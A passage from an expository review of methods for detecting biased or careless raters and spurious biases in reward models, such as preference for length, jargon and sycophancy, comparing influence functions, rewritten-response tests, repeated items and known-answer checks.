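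The model in that study was a simple logistic regression, and the workers wrote examples instead of choosing between responses. Heo, Yun and colleagues found in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) that sums can be much less accurate. They tested six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples to make the task hard. The correlation between the sums and the effects of retraining ranged from strong to nearly zero.

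Summing the effects of individual examples leaves out how they interact. If two examples are nearly identical, removing one may change little because the other remains. Heo and colleagues added a term for the interaction between pairs of examples, which improved the correlation in every setting, by up to 0.67. This correction could matter for raters too, since a rater who always favors long answers supplies many labels that push the model in the same direction.

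Retraining without each rater in turn avoids the approximation but requires a training run per rater. It would suit a small pool whose members each label thousands of pairs. Removing one PRISM participant's roughly 46 ratings would probably change the model less than ordinary randomness in training does.

Removing raters one at a time can also hide a bias that several of them share. Suppose five raters with λ = 2 each supplied 100 of the orchid labels. Removing any one of them raises A's share from 44.6% to 46.5%, but the reward model still scores B higher. A takes the lead only after the developer removes three of the five.

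Influences could also help a developer retrain a rater. In a simulation, Min and colleagues gave an expert and a non-expert different weights for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The non-expert initially agreed with the expert on 73% of pairs. The researchers then inferred new weights for the non-expert from which of its labels helped or harmed the model, and this increased agreement by 15.8%. Nobody has tested whether people can change their weights this way.

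### Rewriting answers to test the reward model

A developer can also test the reward model directly by changing one feature of a response and seeing whether the score rises. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking a general effect of rewriting for an effect of the feature.

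For each feature, people compared 100 such pairs, with three judgments per pair. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

Some of this disagreement reflects the difficulty of the comparisons. Excluding ties and three-way splits, individual human judgments differed from the majority in about 22% of cases on average. The figure for a new judge would be higher, because each person's own vote helped form the majority.

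Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data to see where the errors came from. When only one response contained jargon, the labels favored it 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices.

This kind of error can occur even when raters are unbiased. Suppose expert answers are usually more accurate and also contain more jargon. Careful raters will choose them for their accuracy, but the reward model may learn to reward the jargon. Fitting β or λ wouldn't identify the cause, and replacing the raters wouldn't help.

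Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature was the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark for reward models. Disagreement clearly fell for jargon and vagueness. It fell by only 3.4 percentage points for length, which could be chance, and rose slightly for list formatting and sycophancy.

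The same pairs could also test individual raters. Participants in this study judged at most three pairs per feature, so the study provides no estimates for individuals. If a developer gave each rater 50 pairs that differed only in length, the share of pairs in which the rater chose the longer response would have a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. This would measure the rater's tendency to choose longer responses without a model of how the rater chooses.

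### Repeated items and known answers

Repeating items is a good way to find raters who choose at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with the common practice of having an expert check a sample of labels. It argues that expert checks work badly for preferences because careful people can disagree.

If 70% of careful people prefer A to B, a careful rater and a careful expert will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a rater who chooses at random will agree with the expert 50% of the time. It would take about 300 such checks to have an 80% chance of telling these two raters apart. If careful raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time, about 20 repeated comparisons would be enough.

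Liu and colleagues assume that careless raters choose at random, so their analysis doesn't cover raters who are biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues note that finding raters who interpret a criterion differently requires other evidence, such as asking them how they understood it.

Known-answer items can catch such raters if some of the correct answers go against the suspected bias, as in the earlier set of 20 planted pairs. Known answers are harder to find for matters of taste, where there may be no correct choice.

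*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests an approximation that takes fewer resources, in which users compare responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless users may choose each about equally often. However, if the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who just picks the longer answer will look attentive.

### What each method requires and can detect

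The methods differ most in whether they can detect a bias that every rater shares.

| Method | Main cost | Needs rater identities? | Can it detect a shared bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | Judging every label, plus known examples for each bias | No | Yes, if the judge recognizes the bias |
| Influence functions | About 50 trusted comparisons and 11 hours of computing per 100,000 labels | Only for totals by rater | Yes, if the trusted comparisons are free of it |
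| Retraining without each rater | One training run per rater, plus trusted comparisons | Yes | No, because the other raters keep it in the data |
| Rewritten responses | About $300 in participant pay per feature | No, when testing the reward model | Yes, if the people judging the rewrites don't share it |
| Known-answer items | Writing the items and paying raters to answer them | Only for individual scores | Yes, if the items go against the bias |
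| Repeated items | 5% to 8% more labels | Yes | No |

The computing time comes from Min and colleagues' setup, and the participant pay from Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. The share of repeats is the one Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

List formatting shows why it matters who judges the rewrites. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, so disagreement was low. A developer who considered this preference a bias would have to set a different target, because more human judgments of the same kind would show the same preference.

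Searching existing labels can't help a developer decide whom to hire. A λ from a gambling task would be available before a rater had labeled anything, which is its main advantage over influence functions and retraining. But a developer could give applicants known-answer items or rewritten pairs just as early, and those are much more like the job.
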